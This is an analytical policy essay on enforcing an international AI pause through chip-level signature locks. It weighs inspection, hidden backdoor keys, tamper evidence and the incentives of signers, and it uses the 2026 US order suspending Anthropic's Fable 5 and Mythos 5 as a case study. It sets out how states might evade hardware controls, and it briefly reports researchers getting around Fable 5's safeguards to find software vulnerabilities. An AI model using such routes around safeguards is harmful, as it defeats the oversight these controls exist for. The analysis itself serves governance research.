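A recent smuggling case suggests how far people will go to deceive inspectors. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice accused three men of diverting servers containing restricted AI technology to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in 2025. It alleges that they set up thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing the real servers. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that cameras recorded two of the alleged conspirators using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers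 onto the replicas, and that the replicas later fooled a US Commerce Department audit. A state hiding exempt chips would have an easier job than the alleged smugglers, because it could show inspectors real, compliant chips.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips, identified by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. This would suit a global signature well, because inspectors could examine the chip itself in a laboratory instead of looking at a label. Their registry would cover American exports and, ideally, re-exports. The Chip Security Act likewise covers only exported chips. China would learn nothing from either about chips that never left the United States, which are the ones a rival would worry about most.

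A complete list has to start at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of their equipment, keeping representatives of each major bloc on site, and possibly locking machines so that switching to a new design requires an international representative's approval. This is also the best defence against unlocked military chips, which would need their own production run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical inspection of factories as highly feasible within a year, and a secret chip supply chain as very difficult to build. The method fails if a chip-making state refuses to admit inspectors, but the refusal would at least be public.

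Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on inspecting declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to assess everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities. For AI chips, evidence beyond inspections could include satellite images, unexplained electricity use and reports from intelligence agencies.

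Monitoring power use would be especially informative during a pause, because every large AI data centre should then be nearly idle. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone can't otherwise distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide at a known site. Unknown sites would remain a problem, as would military sites whose operators claim to be doing other work. Evidence from power use would also arrive only after the exempt party had started to benefit.

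### Looking for a hidden second key

Suppose a chip accepts the signers' weekly message and also messages signed with a key that only one government holds. Testers can't discover that the chip accepts the second key by sending it trial messages, because they would have to forge a signature for a key they don't know.

Inspectors have to compare images of the circuitry with the approved design, and Petrie recommends taking apart a statistical sample of finished chips to do so. This destroys the chips, but 299 of them at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost only about $9 million. Sampling works well against a hardwired key because the government would have to alter a whole production run, so the share of exempt chips would probably be large. If the chip stored its keys in memory writable after manufacture, images of the circuitry might match the design perfectly without showing which keys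 the chip trusted. The acceptance circuit should therefore contain no such memory for keys.

A matching image shows only that the factory followed the design, so every chip will match even if the design itself contains a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Both were public, so publication alone is not a complete defence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that mistrustful states design the lock together and justify each choice to one another, so that a choice without a good reason would stand out.

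They also suggest that two rival blocs could each build the protective enclosures for the other's chips. Neither would have a motive to leave a weakness the other could use. They advise against doing the same with the processor that enforces the rules, because a bloc could add a way to stop its rival's chips. The same objection applies to the signature-checking circuit, so the blocs should design it jointly.

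An image also can't show who holds copies of the signers' private keys, so it offers no protection against a secret authorization.

### Tamper-evident chips instead of tamper-proof ones

No lock is likely to withstand a determined state indefinitely. Petrie's design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. It is meant mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars, and Petrie treats an attack by a state as the more ambitious case. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each circuit leave enough room for the usual protections against physical attack.

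Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need tamper-proof chips, and sets a different standard for each kind of adversary. For companies and well-funded non-state groups, defeating the lock should cost more than complying. For states, the hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can detect later. Ansari compares this to the IAEA's approach to nuclear material. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state with specialized laboratories, so Ansari considers a backdoor inserted across a whole production run the more serious danger.

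Tamper evidence is a sensible standard in the years before a pause. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips log when they are switched on and off, and that owners be required to explain any gaps. This would make it harder to remove and modify chips unnoticed. Other states could then respond to a violation while their own chips were still running.

The standard is weaker once a pause has begun. A state could test a method on a few chips and wait until the pause to use it on the rest. If inspectors found the traces six months later, that state would already have had half a year of computing while its rivals had none. Inspections would have to continue throughout the pause, and states would have to agree in advance what happens when an inspector is turned away. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with states' consent and cannot enforce compliance on its own, and that border detectors can pick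 up nuclear material but not AI chips. Tamper evidence also does not help against a hidden key, because nobody has tampered with the chip.

### A signer that frees its own chips

Exempt chips are most dangerous when a signer has them. In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a signer secretly removes the signature requirement from its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's. They write that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make an agreement unacceptable to many key states.

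Firmware in their system might keep working for months after the signer refused to sign, but chips that need a weekly signature would stop within days. The signer wouldn't have to defeat a lock to keep computing if it had enough unlocked chips from a maker outside the scheme. It could also present its refusal as a safety measure, since the scheme is meant to stop everyone.

When all chips comply, no coalition of signers can use a global signature to stop a rival's chips while keeping its own running. Signers with exempt chips can do this if enough of them refuse to sign, because their own chips don't need the signature. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, one such signer is enough. With per-device licences, if every chip complied, it would take all three signers. A global signature with exempt chips can therefore protect a state less well than the licences it was meant to improve on.

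If one party gets its chips running without the signature, the others also can't quickly restart theirs, because they need either that party's signature or time to defeat their own locks. If the shutdown were only legal, they could switch their chips back on the same day. Aarne and Petrie similarly suspect that agreements that rely on verification may be more stable than agreements that chips enforce automatically, because the side that cheats first gains a smaller lead.

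Their simple model of two rival states gives a sense of how much the lead matters. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the AI race is worth U, and losing it is worth 0. An uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both with probability d. Otherwise, the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability w. Neither state gains by cheating if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

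With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie find it plausible that quick detection would keep w below that level. But if a signer could freeze its rival's chips and keep its own running, w might be 0.9. The left side would then be about 1.2, and cheating would be advantageous unless the states believed that a race had more than a 26 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The model leaves out a great deal, including the chance that the state whose chips were frozen would respond with military force.

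Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let fewer approvers extend the current firmware, which corresponds to requiring fewer signatures. Under a 2-of-3 rule, one signer with exempt chips can't stop the others' chips, though two such signers acting together still could. However, an honest signer can no longer start a pause alone.

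## Unequal losses from an equal shutdown

If every chip obeys the global signature, nobody has a secret copy, and a pause stops data centres in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia in the same week, the rule has treated everyone equally. A 95 percent tax on wealth would also treat everyone equally, but it would take far more money from the rich and might do more harm to the poor. Similarly, a pause can take the same share of computing from every country and still harm some of them much more than others. A signer with little to lose could therefore misuse a general stop to hurt a rival with a lot to lose.

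### What a 95 percent cut would remove

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe's share is roughly 5 percent.

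China's 10 percent is about twice Epoch AI's earlier estimate for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, but that estimate left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then (range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of China's total and would explain most of the difference.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent. But owners often rent their chips to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and estimates how much computing power each of the five leading developers was using in December 2025.

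The table shows what would happen if everyone took the same 95 percent cut. Google's row overlaps with others because it includes chips used by Google DeepMind and chips that Google rents out.

| Party | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of world total | 68.4 points | 3.6 points |
| China | 10% | 9.5 points | 0.5 points |
| All other countries | 18% | 17.1 points | 0.9 points |
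| Google, as owner | 5,000,000 H100-equivalents | 4,750,000 | 250,000 |
| OpenAI, as user | 1,743,000 | 1,656,000 | 87,000 |
| Google DeepMind, as user | 1,583,000 | 1,504,000 | 79,000 |
| Anthropic, as user | 1,190,000 | 1,130,000 | 60,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, as user | 996,000 | 946,000 | 50,000 |
| SpaceXAI, as user | 615,000 | 584,000 | 31,000 |

The United States would still have about seven times as much computing power as China, but would also have lost about seven times as much. OpenAI would have less than the 103,000 H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2023. The figures for companies that use the chips are uncertain (DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents), and all the company figures are already too low because sales have kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of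 about 2.5 a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google's own chips, more than OpenAI was using nine months earlier.

Most of the chips that a pause would stop are not training the largest models. The median figures for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 30 percent of the world's total. Even at OpenAI, about half of the computing in 2025 went to serving its roughly one billion users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose the advertisements and posts people see, so a pause would damage businesses that have little to do with advanced AI.

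Chip counts also miss losses in countries that import AI services. A Portuguese hospital that uses an American model in an Irish data centre would lose access to it on the same day as a hospital in Ohio, even if Portugal had no AI chips. Companies that rent chips might also have to keep paying for them during a shutdown. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week, and would owe that money for chips it couldn't use unless its contracts had an exception for shutdowns.

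### When a signer gains from stopping everyone

A simple model shows when these differences would tempt a signer. Let L_S be the signer's own loss from a global stop and L_R its rival's loss. Let α be the value that the signer places on each unit of the rival's loss. If α is 0, the signer doesn't care what happens to the rival. If α is 1, costing the rival a dollar is worth as much to the signer as gaining a dollar. The signer gains from a stop if

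α × L_R > L_S, or equivalently α > L_S / L_R.

Suppose the United States and China each hold a required key, and that computing power lost is a fair measure of harm. China gains from a stop if α is above 9.5 / 68.4, or about 0.14. The United States gains only if α is above 7.2, meaning it is willing to lose more than seven units of computing power for each unit China loses. These thresholds don't depend on the size of the cut, which cancels out of the ratio.

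If neither state values the other's loss as highly as its own (both values of α are below 1), at most one of them can gain from a shutdown, and it is never the one with more to lose. Mutual loss therefore deters both states when their losses are similar. When their losses are very different, it deters the leader but does little to deter the lagging state. Per-device licences would reverse this if the leader controlled them.

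The result depends heavily on how states value computing power. If each doubling is worth the same whatever the starting amount, then every state loses the same value from a 95 percent cut (the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0). Both thresholds become 1, and mutual loss deters the two states equally. Revenue figures suggest a larger difference between the states' losses. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Nobody has comparable figures for military value, which might matter more to a government than revenue.

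A signer would also count its allies' losses against a shutdown. A European signer whose hospitals and banks use American models would have reason to keep American chips running, while a signer with few such ties would be freer to stop them.

A lagging state might also want to stop a race it expects to lose by more each year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. However, a pause doesn't stop chip factories. If American companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause, they would have a larger lead when it ended, although they might not want to pay for chips they couldn't use.

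The model can include sincere concern about AI. If B is the harm a signer expects the pause to prevent, the signer gains from stopping when B + α × L_R > L_S. Suppose both states see the same warning sign and set B at 20, in the units of the table, with α at 0.1. China would gain from a pause, because 20 + 6.8 is far above its loss of 9.5. The United States would not, because 20 + 1 is far below its loss of 68.4. The two states would disagree about whether to pause even if they agreed completely about the danger, and if any one signer can impose a pause, the state with the least to lose makes the decision.

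### Threatening a stop to win concessions

A lagging state might gain more from threatening a shutdown than from carrying it out. The leader would avoid 68.4 units of harm by conceding, so it might share technology or lift trade restrictions to keep its chips running.

The leader should believe the threat if α is 0.2, because China would gain 4.2 units by carrying it out. If α is 0.1, China would lose about 2.7 units and might be bluffing. Even then, China would gain on average from the stop if the concession were worth 10 units and the stop had more than a 27 percent chance of winning it.

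The leader has reasons to refuse, even when a single concession would hurt it less than the pause. Giving in invites another demand a few months later, and the leader can make the threat less attractive by retaliating with tariffs or sanctions. States could also agree that a signer that starts a pause must put down a deposit and would lose it if an independent panel later finds there was no danger. In the example with α at 0.2, any deposit worth more than 4.2 units would remove the gain. But the panel would have to judge whether a disaster would have happened without the pause, and a signer that feared losing its deposit might hesitate in a real emergency.

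### Chokepoints that cannot single anyone out

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of global networks against its adversaries. Networks such as international banking depend on a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from it or use it as a chokepoint to cut off an adversary's access. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) applies a similar distinction to American cloud and AI services, using "kill switch" for cutting off a service and "long arm" for obtaining the data.

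Selective denial is powerful partly because the state imposing it loses so little. In February 2026, the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. According to Chavez, the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never finalized the measure. The United States lost almost nothing, so in the model L_S was close to zero and even a very small α would have been enough.

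If signers can only shut down all the chips at once, power shifts to whichever signer can best endure a shutdown. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and sell AI services to much of the world. This gives the United States leverage when chips can be denied selectively, but makes it the easiest signer to hurt with a global shutdown.

The signers also can't reward anyone for cooperating. A bank that drops a sanctioned customer keeps its own access to dollars, whereas a state that gives the signers everything they ask for still loses the use of its chips if another state refuses. Everyone harmed by the stop has a reason to pressure the signer responsible. The signers can't use the system to collect information either, because chips receive the weekly message without sending anything back.

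These limits apply only to the signature. Chavez points out that even a European-owned service may run on American chips, software and models, so the US government could still cut off new supplies or updates to chosen customers.

Chavez gives one example of a government using hardware design to give up its power to deny others a service. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal through a feature called Selective Availability, while its military could still get accurate positions. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the feature. A promise not to use the feature would have been easier to withdraw, and Chavez notes that Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

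### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, an American order aimed at foreigners cut off everyone. Anthropic, the US company behind Claude, had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for cyberdefence.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models running. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

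The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models.

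The cutoff widened in two steps. Lutnick chose to apply the order to every foreigner, although *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review points out that the export rule he cited concerns users from a defined set of countries. Only the second step came from an inability to discriminate. Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart, so it had to cut off everyone, including American users whom the order did not cover.

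This inability evidently didn't stop the government from issuing the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. Officials may not have expected Americans to lose access at all, in which case the prospect of that loss couldn't have deterred them.

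The breadth of the harm may have shortened the cutoff. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then a customer had sued, and G7 leaders had reportedly discussed a special channel to restore access for trusted allies. But Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Nobody outside the talks can say how much the filter mattered compared with the legal and diplomatic pressure.

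Before lifting the controls completely, the government made them selective. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex to a letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic describes the approved organizations as American, so allies were still waiting when some US companies got their access back. When a general cutoff hurts many people, the authority can relieve the pressure by exempting those it most needs to satisfy, but a working global signature would prevent such exemptions.

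The case is a weak test of whether mutual loss deters a government, because the United States lost only two models, while a global stop would have shut down every large model at once. The government itself may have had even less to lose. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and was looking for other suppliers.

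The available evidence suggests that the inability to discriminate widened the harm immediately but restrained the government only slowly, if at all. Kessler later told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

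### Punishing one violator

Chavez's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Buterin's. When a government restricts a whole model or service, Chavez wants it to use the narrowest restriction that works, limited if possible to particular uses, institutions or users. The US government could then respond to misuse of Fable 5 without cutting off a hospital in Canada. Global signatures are designed to rule out this kind of targeting, so they can't be used to punish a cheat without punishing everyone.

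Unequal losses are a serious objection to using the signature to enforce a treaty. If a company with 1 percent of the world's computing power breaks the rules, stopping it with the global signature also stops the other 99 percent. The company can predict that the signers won't do this, so it can keep breaking the rules in small steps, none serious enough to justify a worldwide shutdown. A state can do the same, and it might not mind being caught if it would lose little from a shutdown.

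The loss that keeps an American signer from stopping Chinese chips out of spite would also make it hesitate to order a justified pause when a model showed signs of being dangerous. If the evidence were ambiguous, as early evidence usually is, the signers might wait until it was too late. Companies paying billions of dollars a month for chips would put great pressure on them to wait.

One reply is that governments already have other ways to punish a single violator. They can refuse to sell it new chips, freeze its bank accounts or arrest its executives, and a government can cut off the electricity to a data centre on its own territory. MBaer collapsed in a day even though no one had a shutdown switch inside its computers. This reply seems sufficient for ordinary violations by companies.

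This argument is less convincing when a state breaks the rules on its own soil. Export controls don't stop chips that the state already has, and sanctions might take years to change its behaviour. If the violation is a training run that could end in disaster within weeks, a global shutdown may be the only response fast enough, and the danger might be large enough to justify the losses. A treaty could therefore use selective penalties for most violations and keep the global shutdown for emergencies.

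States don't have equal access to these other penalties. The United States controls much of the supply of advanced chips and access to dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Relying on trade and financial penalties to enforce a treaty would give Washington much of the selective power that the signature was meant to deny it. The main improvement for China would be that its existing chips kept running during a dispute.

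Governments could also reduce the harm from a shutdown by preparing for it. Chavez proposes keeping AI systems for health care and other essential services running even during a full cutoff of an ally. Signers can't exempt a hospital's data centre from a global signature, so hospitals would need backup systems that run on laptops and other small hardware outside the scheme. These backups would have to use weaker models, and hospitals would need to test the backups before a shutdown began.
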